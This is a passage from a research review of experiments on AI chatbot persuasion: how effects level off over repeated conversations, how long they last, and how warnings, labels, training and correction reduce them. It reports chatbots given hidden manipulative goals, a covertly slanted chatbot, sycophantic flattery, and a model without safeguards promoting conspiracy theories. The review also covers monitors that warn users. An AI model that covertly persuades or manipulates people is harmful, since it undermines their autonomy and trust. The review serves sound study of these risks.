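A success rate can also fall because the model abandons the position it was assigned. Jones and colleagues kept all five conversations in the model's memory and found that this happened in 0.8% of first conversations and 9.0% of fifth ones. When the participant initially disagreed, the model succeeded 71% of the time if it held its position and 8% of the time if it conceded.

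Part of the increase comes from the design, because in the last conversation of Experiment 3 the model always had to argue for a falsehood against someone who was confident of the correct answer. One puzzle, about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, accounted for almost half of all concessions. The choice of model probably mattered too. GPT-4.5 made all the concessions, and GPT-5 made none in 702 conversations, although its puzzles no longer included the sourdough one.

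A user's opinion can level off because the chatbot has changed its behavior. If a chatbot arguing about tax policy remembered a user's objections from March and had stopped pressing its case by June, the user's opinion would stop shifting even though further argument might still have moved it. A researcher would have to read the later conversations to tell whether this had happened.

### Four weeks on one topic

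The Talk2AI project kept both the topic and the AI model the same across each participant's four weekly conversations. The 770 participants, all Italian adults, discussed climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation. They began each session by writing at least 50 words about their own view, then had ten exchanges with the AI.

Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, analysed the ratings that participants gave after each session. How firmly people held to their initial arguments changed little over the four weeks, which the researchers interpret as people staying anchored to their first opinion. Some participants still reported that the conversations had changed their views. They tended to trust AI more, be more agreeable and extraverted, and score higher on need for cognition. Together with demographics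 and engagement measures, such traits predicted 34% of the variation in reported opinion change and 26% of the variation in conviction. Models that accounted for repeated answers from the same person gave similar results and showed strong individual differences.

The Friedkin–Johnsen model would predict stable conviction for people with a strong anchor. In the earlier example with a 60% anchor, most of the movement happens in the first round, so measurements that began after that round would show almost no change. Talk2AI participants first rated their conviction after the first conversation. Their stable ratings are therefore consistent with influence that levelled off almost at once, but equally consistent with no influence at all.

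The AI's instructions also matter. According to Carrillo and colleagues, the model had a hidden instruction to point out fallacies in the participant's arguments, and later instructions to keep its replies short and stay on the subject. The instructions did not specify which side to take. A model that criticises whatever a person writes might push them one way in the first week and another way in the second, which would leave the average almost unchanged.

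### Whether only susceptible people are persuaded

The paper's title makes a strong claim. If AI could persuade only a susceptible minority, its influence on any topic would level off once that minority had changed their minds. Several features of the study make it hard to draw that conclusion.

Participants rated how much each conversation had changed their opinion. People who trust AI may be more likely to say it changed their opinion, whether or not it did. The result for need for cognition gives a reason to worry about such self-reports. People who enjoy effortful thinking reported more change in Talk2AI, but they were the best at resisting persuasion in Jones and colleagues' experiments, which compared answers before and after each conversation. Both results could be right because the subjects were different, but a reflective person might also say that a discussion had changed their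 thinking when their view was much the same.

Timing also complicates the role of trust. Participants rated their trust in AI before every conversation, but from the second week onwards they had already talked with the same model at least once. Someone the AI had impressed in the first week could start the second with more trust, which would make trust partly a result of persuasion as well as a cause of it.

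The ready-made replies probably biased the results in the opposite direction. In the first few exchanges, the interface offered participants phrases for asking for more detail, telling the model it was wrong or asking whether it was sure. These phrases helped people who would ordinarily have gone along with a chatbot to argue with it, so some may have looked less persuadable than they are. The heavy dropout may also have removed the most resistant people from the data, which adds to the uncertainty.

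A comparison group matters most for the claim that only people who trust AI can be persuaded. To support it, researchers would have to find that the beliefs of people with low trust in AI moved no more than those of similar people who had no such conversations, but every participant in Talk2AI talked with an AI. The results are good evidence that people differ in how much change they report, and that people who trust AI more tend to report more change. They give no reason to assume a sharp line between people who can be persuaded and people who can't, which a mover–stayer plateau would require.

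### A month of daily conversations

The longest of these experiments focused more on relationships with AI than on arguments. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults to have 20 conversations of five to ten minutes, one every weekday for four weeks. Half of the participants discussed their emotional and personal lives, and half debated British policy. About 91% of those who had at least one conversation reached the final session, so dropout is much less of a concern than in Talk2AI.

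Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector, an adjustment to a model's internal activity, to make Meta's Llama 3.1 more or less "relationship-seeking". The model was cold and formal at one extreme, while at the other it joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user. The researchers call the strength of this setting the dose, which is different from the number of arguments in a conversation.

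Participants found a moderately warm model the most engaging and became most attached to it, while the warmest setting put some of them off. The persuasive effect of factual claims, by contrast, kept rising across the range that researchers have tested.

After the first conversation, participants rated the warm models about 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was about 4 points, because ratings had fallen for the warm models and risen for the cold ones. At that pace, half of the difference disappears in about 15 conversations, or three weeks at one conversation per weekday. Helpfulness ratings stayed steady throughout.

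Participants grew more attached to the AI even as it appealed to them less. Each week, they rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, and the average rose by 1.9 points a week, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose access. Their sense that the AI understood them fell by 1.7 points a week. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it. The odds of doing so were about twice as high as among 1,506 other people who had talked with the AI only once.

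None of these ratings measures whether the AI changed anyone's mind. Attachment could still affect influence indirectly, because a user who feels drawn back to a chatbot gives it more opportunities to persuade, even if each conversation is no more persuasive than before.

### Beliefs about the AI itself

Kirk and colleagues did measure some beliefs, though the model was not instructed to argue for them. On a scale from tool to friend, users of warm models rated their AI 14.5 points higher than users of cold models did. The difference appeared at the first weekly measurement and did not change significantly over the next three. This is the clearest case of levelling off in the experiments with repeated conversations. Most of the change came within the first week, although the data can't show whether it took one conversation or five.

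Beliefs about consciousness seem to have built up more slowly. After a month, users of warm models scored 4.9 points higher than users of cold ones on a set of questions about whether AI systems are really conscious and have feelings. Among people who had a single conversation, the difference was 0.9 points and not significant. Kirk and colleagues infer that changing people's beliefs about AI in general takes repeated contact.

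However, people in the month-long study answered right after their last conversation, while people who had talked with the AI once answered about a month afterwards. A single conversation might have had the full 4.9-point effect at first but lost most of it within days. In that case, the month-long group would still finish about 5 points up and the other group near zero, even if the effects of repeated conversations did not accumulate. Asking some people about consciousness right after a single conversation would have separated accumulation from forgetting. A smaller problem is that the researchers randomised the model's warmth within each study but did not randomly assign people to one conversation or 20.

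Half of the participants, nearly a thousand people, debated policy with the AI over a month, and their ratings could provide much better evidence about persuasion. They chose from 25 topics, the AI argued in favour of the policy, and they rated their support before and after every conversation. The study's main results concern liking, attachment, wellbeing and beliefs about AI, and do not show whether the twentieth debate changed people's views as much as the first.

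### What each experiment repeated

In the expert-persuader experiments of 2026, people also discussed policy repeatedly, about four times each, and some discussed the same issue in more than one experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues do not report the AI's effect session by session in their main text, and they refer readers to a supplement for the effects of repeat participation. Their statistical model adjusts for how many conversations a person has already had, but it makes the same adjustment whether the person talked with the AI, with a human persuader or about a neutral subject. It therefore can't show whether the AI in particular became less persuasive with repetition. The researchers have published their data, so anyone could check by letting the AI's effect vary with the number of earlier conversations.

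| Experiment | Conversations per person | Topic | Persuader | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 10 in one sitting | New each time | Same | AI lost about 1 point per question, mostly when arguing for wrong answers |
| Jones and colleagues | 5 in one sitting | New each time | Same | Influence fell if participants learned of errors, otherwise no clear change |
| Carrillo and colleagues | 4, a week apart | Same | Same | Conviction stayed stable |
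| Kirk and colleagues | 20 over four weeks | Participants chose from 25 | Same | Appeal fell, attachment grew, view of the AI as a friend settled within a week |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | About 4 | Usually new | Assigned afresh each time | Main text gives no estimate by session |

Changing the topic gives the persuader a fresh set of beliefs to work on each time, so any decline in its influence must come from something that carries over between topics, such as distrust, boredom or a persuader that gives up. The quiz and the puzzles are therefore good tests of learned resistance, but they cannot show an AI running out of receptive users. A chatbot that had persuaded everyone it could on tax would start afresh on housing, with the same influence as before unless users had learned to distrust it.

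Keeping both the topic and the persuader the same comes closer to the tax chatbot's situation, but it makes the possible causes hard to separate. If a user's opinion stops moving after the third conversation about tax, the arguments may have run out, or the user may have stopped believing the chatbot. Talk2AI can't show which happened. It also lacks a control group and a fixed direction of argument, so it can't establish how much persuasion there was in the first place. Kalla's eight-week field experiment, described in a later section, has both of these features. To tell the causes apart, researchers could have a new persuader take over the same topic halfway through. If opinions started moving again when the new persuader repeated the old arguments, users had stopped believing the original chatbot. If opinions moved only in response to new arguments, the old ones had run out.

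## Follow-up surveys: how much of the change remains

Researchers measure retention by asking participants the original questions again weeks or months after a conversation, with no further conversation in between. As in the forgetting model, people whose views have drifted back can be persuaded again, so the results help show where influence would level off.

### After one month

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later for ten issues on which the public had moderate views, and 42% remained for a much broader set of issues. The remaining effect was still clearly distinguishable from zero.

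Lin and colleagues re-surveyed the Americans from their presidential election experiment after more than a month and estimated that 34% of the effect remained. Vargiu and Nai cite this result against the criticism that the initial shifts were too volatile to matter. However, the estimate comes from an unusual method. The researchers tested how well each person's change during the conversation predicted their change by the follow-up, rather than comparing the audiences of the pro-Harris and pro-Trump chatbots again. Retention was 34% if people who had moved 10 points were typically still 3.4 points from where they started.

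Lin and colleagues planned this method in advance because the ordinary comparison easily misses small effects. In their simulations, the ordinary comparison detected a significant remaining effect 41% of the time, compared with 85% for the new method. But the new estimate no longer rests on random assignment. Someone might change their rating because the survey made them think harder about the candidates, and if that change lasted, it would count as retained persuasion. They consider this very unlikely because only about eight minutes of conversation separated the first two ratings.

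In the randomised comparison, 26% of the initial effect remained, which is less than one point on the 100-point scale and not significantly different from zero. The voting intention results show how imprecise this comparison is. Straight after the conversation, people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 percentage points more likely than the other group to intend to vote for Harris, and at follow-up the gap was still 3.0 points. The corresponding gap for Trump fell from 2.2 points to zero. This difference is more likely to be due to chance than to the conversation permanently affecting one voting intention and not the other.

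Lin and colleagues also looked for causes of the decay. If opposing messages were weakening the effect, people who followed election news closely should have lost more of it, but they did not clearly do so. The decay also did not clearly depend on whether people could recall anything about the conversation, although the estimates do not rule out sizeable differences.

### After two to ten months

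The best-known claim of lasting influence comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), in which GPT-4 Turbo talked with Americans about a conspiracy theory they believed. The original paper, as Nieman Lab reported, found that belief fell by 20% on average and that the effect "persisted undiminished for at least 2 months". In September 2026, correction files appeared on the study's data page, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The abstract there now gives 2,044 participants for the main analyses, down from 2,190 in the original paper. The two-month result predates the correction, which may have changed it.

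Hackenburg and colleagues waited much longer to follow up on the expert-persuader experiments. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations (median ten), they invited everyone to rate the same policies again, and 2,782 of the 4,055 people in the policy experiments did. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so about 14% remained. The margin of error runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, or roughly 3% to 26% of the original effect. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

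The remaining 1.9 points make it less likely that the original results merely reflected careless answers or people telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, since those people would be unlikely to lean the AI's way months later. There was also reason to expect AI persuasion to fade unusually fast, because its long, rapid messages leave little time for scrutiny, and opinions formed without much scrutiny tend to be less stable. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign of faster fading, as the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the human persuaders'.

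The ten-month figure also suggests that decay slows. If 40% of an effect survived each month, about a hundredth of one per cent would remain after ten months. If the effect instead shrank at a constant monthly rate to 14% of its original size after ten months, 82% would remain after the first month, about twice what the 2025 experiments found. The two studies used different models and prompts, so their results don't form a single curve, but a constant rate fits them badly. Coppock's experiments with written arguments also showed a rapid early loss and then little further change.

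Donations are harder to interpret. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus and could again give part of it to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. This does not show that effects on donations fade faster than effects on opinions. The AI had originally raised 14.7 pence more per person than the canvassers, and at follow-up its lead was 1.4 pence, with a margin of error from −2.2 to 5.0. If 14% of the original lead had survived, it would have been about 2 pence, which is well within that range.

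### Moral judgments after two weeks

Two small studies from 2026 report much higher retention, though over a shorter period. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the person had rated an act above the midpoint and for severity if below. For comparison, participants also rated acts that they discussed with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. Forty-seven people returned two weeks later, and Teng and colleagues report that the effects had strengthened.

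Their averages do not support that description for the larger group, in which the chatbot urged leniency. That group's ratings fell from 7.48 to 6.98 during the session and to 6.81 by the follow-up, but ratings of the comparison acts also fell by 0.17 points over those two weeks. Subtracting the change in the comparison acts leaves an effect of 0.47 points at both the end of the session and the follow-up, so the effect lasted but did not grow. The severity group had only 26 people, and their ratings did not change significantly between the end of the conversation and the follow-up.

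Even full retention could reflect regression to the mean rather than persuasion. A person who happens to rate an act unusually harshly will tend to rate it closer to the middle next time. The chatbot always argued in that direction, so the shift would look like persuasion. It would also look permanent, because the original chance rating would have no reason to recur. The comparison acts might not reveal the effect, because they included both harsh and lenient ratings, whose shifts could cancel out in the average. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled out this explanation.

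*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 124 people and gave them much more exposure to the AI. Participants discussed 20 moral dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that reasoned either from moral rules or from consequences, and each had about 49 exchanges with it. They also answered the dilemmas alone a week before the discussions and again two weeks after. By then, 72% of the shift towards rule-based judgment and 81% of the shift towards judging by consequences remained, measured from each group's own starting point.

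This part of the study had no group without AI, but the two randomly assigned groups can serve as comparisons for each other. By that comparison, retention was 57% for rule-based judgment and 83% for judgment by consequences. With only about 60 people in each group, the difference could easily be chance. These figures also don't show that changes in moral views last longer than changes in political ones, because an effect that shrinks by the same proportion each day and reaches 40% after a month would still be at about 63% after half a month.

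In both studies, participants judged the same cases again, so some may have remembered and repeated their earlier answers. Lyu and colleagues consider two weeks long enough to limit this problem.

### Dropout and differences between subjects

Retention figures cover only people who return for the follow-up, and those who don't may have kept more or less of the change. Lin and colleagues cautiously assumed that the 16% of participants who did not return had fully reverted to their original views, which lowered their estimate from 34% to 25%. In the expert-persuader experiments, 31% did not return. If they had kept none of the effect, the average of 1.9 points would fall to about 1.3, or 10% of the original effect.

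In those experiments, people who had talked with the AI returned at similar rates to people who had talked with human persuaders, and the AI's lead remained after adjusting for dropout. These checks support the comparison between AI and humans more directly than they support the 1.9-point figure, which was measured against the control group. Dropout is also a concern for Lyu and colleagues, who lost 21% of their recruits over the three sessions.

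Two other studies measured changes in intellectual humility and in confidence about political views after about two weeks. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested whether talking with an AI could make 400 people readier to accept that they might be wrong. An estimated 102% of the effect remained after 14 days, but the margin of error is wide enough that about half of it could have disappeared. In *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, Sevi and Mekik had GPT-4 challenge or reinforce the views of 1,293 adults on issues such as housing and immigration. GPT-4 lowered confidence in those views by about 4 points, and the effect persisted 10 to 21 days later. It was less reliable at raising confidence.

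| Time since conversation | Subject | Share of effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | Immorality of everyday acts | About 100% |
| Two weeks | Moral dilemmas | 57% and 83% |
| Two weeks | Intellectual humility | 102% |
| One month | British policy issues | 36–42% |
| Over a month | American presidential candidates | 26–34% |
| Two months | Conspiracy theories | No decline in the original paper |
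| Median ten months | British policy issues | 14% |

The reported effect on conspiracy beliefs lasted longer than the one-month political effects and shrank less, possibly because people who learn that a specific factual claim is false have little reason to believe it again, whereas voters keep hearing arguments on both sides about candidates and taxes. But the studies also used different AI models, conversations and measures of belief. A fair test would have the same AI argue about several subjects and survey everyone again after the same interval.

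### What monthly conversations would add up to

Suppose that one conversation with the tax chatbot moves a user by 10 points, that 40% of any accumulated effect survives each month, and that the user talks with it monthly. The effect straight after each conversation is

new effect = 0.4 × previous effect + 10

This gives 10 points after the first conversation, then 14, 15.6 and 16.2, approaching a limit of 10 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 16.7. After four conversations, the user has reached 97% of that limit. Decay alone therefore produces a plateau within about four conversations, even if the user grows no more resistant and the chatbot's arguments stay equally persuasive.

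The measured plateau also depends on when researchers take ratings. Ratings taken just before each conversation would show an effect approaching 6.7 points instead of 16.7, because they would miss the temporary rise after each one.

More frequent contact raises the level at which the effect settles. With the same rate of decay, two conversations a month would bring the effect to about 27 points, while one every three months would bring it to 10.7, barely more than a single conversation achieves. In all three cases, the gap between the current effect and its final level shrinks by 60% a month, so the effect levels off at the same pace in calendar time.

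These calculations describe average movement on a scale, not the share of users persuaded. Under the forgetting model, if each monthly conversation persuaded 10% of those who currently disagreed and 60% of converts lapsed each month, that share would level off at about 14%.

A constant 40% may also be too low in the long run, since the ten-month results suggest that part of the effect fades very slowly. Suppose that 1.4 of the 10 points never fade, and that the rest fade quickly enough to leave 4 points in total after a month. With monthly conversations, the total after each of the first four would be 10, 14, 16.2 and 17.8 points, much like the earlier sequence. But every conversation would add another 1.4 permanent points, so the total would reach 29 after twelve conversations and keep rising. Researchers who stopped measuring after four months could easily mistake this curve for a plateau.

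All of these examples assume that every conversation is as effective as the first, which nobody has shown. If later conversations added only 5 points each, because the user had already heard the best arguments, then with 40% retention the sequence would be 10, 9, 8.6 and 8.4. The change would peak after the first conversation, and later ones would only slow its decline. But a later conversation might have more effect than the first if a short reminder could restore a change that had faded. Researchers could test this during a re-survey by randomly giving some of the returning participants another conversation on the same issue.

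## Experiments on warnings, training and correction

A chatbot can persuade people again after their views have drifted, unless they have since learned to resist it. The theory of learned resistance comes from consumer research. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, proposed that people gradually learn what persuaders want and which tactics they use, and draw on that knowledge when deciding how to respond. For example, a customer hears a shop assistant's compliment differently once they see it as a sales technique.

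Under the model, telling people about a chatbot's attempt to persuade them should weaken its effect, and long experience of chatbots might do the same. Nearly all the experiments test the effect of telling people.

A one-off warning wouldn't by itself make influence level off. In the earlier model of identical users who never forget, halving the chance of persuasion from 7.6% to 3.8% per conversation doubles the half-time from about 9 conversations to 18, but the share of users persuaded still approaches 100%. If 20% of persuaded users lapse each period, the same change lowers the plateau from 28% to 16%, and the share persuaded approaches it slightly more slowly. Resistance could make influence level off only if it grew over successive conversations, as it seemed to in the quiz where people caught Claude arguing for wrong answers.

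### Labels that reveal the author or the aim

The European Union's AI Act requires labels on some AI-generated content. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a label makes text less persuasive. The researchers had 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told one randomly chosen group that an expert AI model had written the message, told another that a human policy expert had, and told a third nothing about the author.

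Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed this by only 0.1 points compared with no label, and the margin of error rules out a reduction of more than about a fifth of the effect. About 95% of readers who saw the label believed it, so they had not simply ignored it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes some earlier experiments in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label. Gallegos and colleagues instead measured changes in support, and people may rate an argument lower even when it has changed their views.

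*Labeling AI-generated media online* found in two experiments that labels lowered belief in an AI-generated image's implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. The labels probably worked because a photograph is evidence only if a camera took it, whereas readers can weigh an argument without knowing who wrote it.

In conversations, a label that reveals the chatbot's aim reduces persuasion more than one that discloses only that it is an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared two disclosure cards, identical except that one also told users about the chatbot's intent to persuade and its methods. The extra information reduced persuasion by 6.8 points, while the card that disclosed only the AI source made almost no difference. Users who read about the intent also scored 0.7 points higher on a seven-point measure of persuasion knowledge, as Friestad and Wright's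 model would predict. They did not leave the conversation early, so shorter exposure does not explain the reduced persuasion.

### Warnings about motives and political bias

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested warning people, in a few sentences, that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, a model then argued about housing policy or one of 15 other political topics. The warning reduced the change in people's attitudes by an estimated 48%, with an uncertainty range of 37% to 60%. Also telling people which side the model would take made no detectable difference.

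The figure of 48% depends on how the results are combined. The average reduction was 2.1 points, about a quarter of the 8.4 points that people moved without a warning. Both averages are imprecise, especially the 8.4. Either percentage might also be too low, because the model argued against nearly everyone's starting view, so some of the movement in both groups was probably regression to the mean, which no warning could prevent.

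DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied a more partisan message. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, tried to change their minds over three rounds of conversation. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message added facts about the political ties of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

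Without any message, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest message, it fell by 0.86 points, a 28% reduction in persuasion (margin of error 16% to 40%). The version without Altman reduced persuasion by 23%. The share of people who gave up their misconception entirely fell from 34% to 22%.

Participants who had read the strongest message wrote more and argued back more, so they had not simply disengaged. They were also somewhat less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. In ordinary use, an AI's reputation for bias could therefore reduce how often people have such conversations with it, as well as the chance that each one persuades them.

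DiGiuseppe and Robison also tested a message that AI systems may be biased in no particular direction despite their developers' efforts, and it had no effect. Orchinik and Rand's general warning did have an effect, although it didn't name a side either. Their warning said that a model may have a motive to persuade, while DiGiuseppe and Robison's message described an imperfect tool. People seem to discount an argument more when they suspect a motive than when they expect mistakes, though nobody has compared the two wordings directly.

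Even a disclosed motive may matter less when the conversation is about facts. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had an AI argue against conspiracy theories that people believed. Belief fell by 10.9 points in the standard version and by 9.1 among 132 people who knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Knowing this reduced the AI's effect by an estimated 1.8 points, but the true change could be anywhere from a 6.1-point reduction to a 2.5-point increase. The 28% reduction that DiGiuseppe and Robison found would be about 3 points here, so the experiment can't rule out an effect that large.

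Warnings may also do little when a chatbot tells people what they want to hear. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels of increasing severity on a chatbot that flattered people who asked for advice about personal conflicts. The labels changed how users saw the chatbot, but didn't make them less convinced that they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship. In the two political experiments, by contrast, the AI usually argued against people's existing views, which gave them a reason to heed the warning.

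### Training people and warning them during the conversation

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tried to teach people how a language model becomes persuasive. One group spent about 15 minutes playing the role of a model in training. They predicted the next word, imitated model answers and picked the replies that would earn the highest reward. A control group watched a video on the history of AI. All 274 participants then interacted with an AI that asked for a charity donation, asked for money without giving a cause, or steered them towards a particular hotel.

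The role-play lowered the odds of persuasion by 42%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if the AI would otherwise persuade 50% of people, it would now persuade 37%. The margin of error runs from a 4% to a 65% reduction. The researchers asked participants to act as if real money would change hands, but none did.

It is unclear why the role-play worked. Participants said they knew more about AI afterwards, but those who reported knowing more were no harder to persuade. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, so a loss of trust doesn't explain the difference either.

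Warnings that appear during the conversation have larger effects. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built a chat window that flags manipulative tactics such as flattery, highlights the wording and explains what hidden aim it might serve. They had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Those who saw the flags moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than those who did not.

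*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a second AI model that watched the conversation and privately warned the user. The 120 participants made decisions such as whom to hire or which fund to invest in. An AI adviser with a hidden goal achieved that goal 65% of the time without the second model and 30% of the time with it, even though the second model was weaker than the adviser.

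### Resistance and discernment

Discernment means rejecting a chatbot's bad arguments while still accepting its good ones. Someone who rejects everything it says can't learn from it. To measure discernment, researchers have to test the same protection against both honest and misleading persuaders, and most of these experiments used only one kind.

| Study | Protection | Reduction in persuasion | Evidence on discernment |
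|---|---|---|---|
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Message about party bias | 28% | None, but people resisted an AI told to be truthful |
| Orchinik and Rand | Short warning | 48% | Not measured; general trust in AI did not clearly fall |
| Fan and colleagues | Role-play | 42% lower odds | Resistance to honest and dubious requests alike |
| Smith and colleagues | Flags during the conversation | 78% | None, as every chatbot was manipulative |
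| Wachowiak and colleagues | Advice from a second AI | 54% | Honest advisers lost 8.6 percentage points |

The party-bias message is the clearest example of how resistance can go wrong. It made people less receptive to arguments that most economists accept, so more of them kept their misconception.

Fan and colleagues point to some signs of discernment. Among participants whom the AI persuaded, those who had done the role-play offered more to the charity than those in the control group ($72 against $63) and less to the AI that gave no cause ($43 against $61). However, the role-play also changed which participants were persuaded. If it put off the less committed donors, the average donation would rise even if nobody had become more discerning.

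Wachowiak and colleagues provide the best evidence, because their participants met both manipulative and honest advisers. The second model reduced the influence of manipulative advisers by 35 percentage points and that of honest advisers by 8.6. But the second model distinguished the manipulative advisers from the honest ones, and users mostly followed its advice. The experiment does not show that people would do better without it.

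The distinction affects where the chatbot's influence would level off. If the tax chatbot's users came to reject everything it said, its influence would level off on every subject, including those where it was right. With discerning users, this would happen only where its case was weak, and a company could increase its influence again by giving it better arguments.

### Correction after false persuasion

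People who have changed their minds can change them back. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a language model argued either for it or against it. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it.

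The researchers then told the misled participants what had happened, and another copy of the model rebutted each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second experiment, which used the ordinary GPT-4o, belief ended 3.2 points below where it had started.

Costello and colleagues conclude that the correction more than undid the damage, which is true compared with people's starting point. But people who heard only the case against their theory ended about 12 points below their starting point in the first experiment and 13 in the second, and those who heard the false case and then the correction ended 6 to 10 points higher than that. Some of the false persuasion may therefore have survived. The correction may instead just have been weaker, since it was not the same treatment as a full conversation against the theory.

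The correction came within minutes and combined an admission of deception with specific counterarguments. An admission alone may have little effect. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose a book, learned afterwards that the system had been steering them, and could then swap the book for cash. The share who kept their book fell by only 1 to 5 percentage points. Some of those who kept it presumably liked the book anyway, but they had also heard no argument against it.

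In an analysis of all four conspiracy experiments, frequent AI users were harder to persuade in either direction, while people who trusted AI were easier to persuade. Using chatbots may teach people to resist them, but the experiments didn't assign how often people used AI, so frequent users may have been more sceptical to begin with.

In the same analysis, Costello and colleagues estimated how far apart a person's belief would end up depending on which side the model took. The gap was 39 points for the most movable quarter of participants and 17.5 points for the least movable. Even the least movable quarter therefore shifted by an average of perhaps 9 points in each direction, so it seems unlikely that a large group of people never move, at least among those who begin unsure.

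### When two systems compete

If a persuaded person remains open to the opposite case, two chatbots can keep taking converts from each other. Suppose a rival argues against the tax chatbot before the same audience, and each of them persuades 7.6% of the other side in every period. The rival's successes then play the part of forgetting in the earlier model. If nobody forgets, the tax chatbot's share settles at

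7.6% ÷ (7.6% + 7.6%) = 50%

instead of 100%, and it covers half the distance in about four periods instead of nine. Competition makes influence level off sooner and lower, although both chatbots go on changing minds. If the rival shut down, reach would start to climb again.

A rival has less effect when people forget quickly. If 20% of converts lapse each period, adding the rival lowers the tax chatbot's plateau from 28% to 22%.

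All this requires people to hear both sides. If half of the users talked only with the tax chatbot and half only with its rival, neither chatbot would offset the other's influence. The two groups' opinions might move apart while the average hardly changed. Hackenburg and colleagues note that elections and fundraising reward whoever out-persuades their rivals, so even when two campaigns largely cancel each other out, a small advantage could decide the result.

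Competition may also favour the side with the better evidence. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 after either hearing two AIs argue opposite sides or consulting a single AI. Overall, judgments were more accurate after the debates. Among people with sceptical views about COVID-19, accuracy rose from 62% to 69% with debate and from 59% to 64% with a single AI, but the difference between these gains could be due to chance.

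People may also be more willing to repeat true beliefs than false ones, which would give the truth a further advantage. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to draft a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. When the AI had argued against the theory, the share willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4 had argued for it, that share rose by only about 9 points, which was not quite statistically significant, even though belief had moved at least as far. False beliefs might therefore have a lower q in the Bass model, because people who privately accept them are reluctant to pass them on. The posts were only drafts, so this is a guess about what people would really publish.

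### How long protection lasts

The experiments on warnings and role-play measured effects in the same session, so they can't show whether the protection lasts until the next day. The closest long-term evidence comes from inoculation, which teaches people about manipulative techniques before they meet them in misinformation. According to the research review in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), a single game or message can build resistance that lasts for weeks, but every kind of protection decays. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) found in five experiments with 11,759 Americans that reminders could make the resistance last longer.

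Talking with a helpful AI doesn't seem to provide the same training. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports that such conversations corrected particular false beliefs but didn't make people better at spotting other false claims on their own.

If protection against chatbots fades in the same way, a single warning would only delay the tax chatbot's influence. In the example with 20% forgetting, reach would climb from 16% back towards 28% once users had forgotten the warning.

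## Field experiments in ordinary use

In nearly all the experiments described so far, researchers arranged the persuasive conversations. In ordinary life, people open a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet or plan a meal, and it can influence their views on a subject such as tax only when that subject comes up. Records of such use are realistic, but *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a review of ways to study people's use of AI over time, cautions that they are not designed to show cause and effect. A field experiment adds random assignment to this realistic setting.

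### Eight weeks with a covertly slanted chatbot

Kalla randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. The first used a chatbot built for the study, which argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject arose naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, but then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to change their minds.

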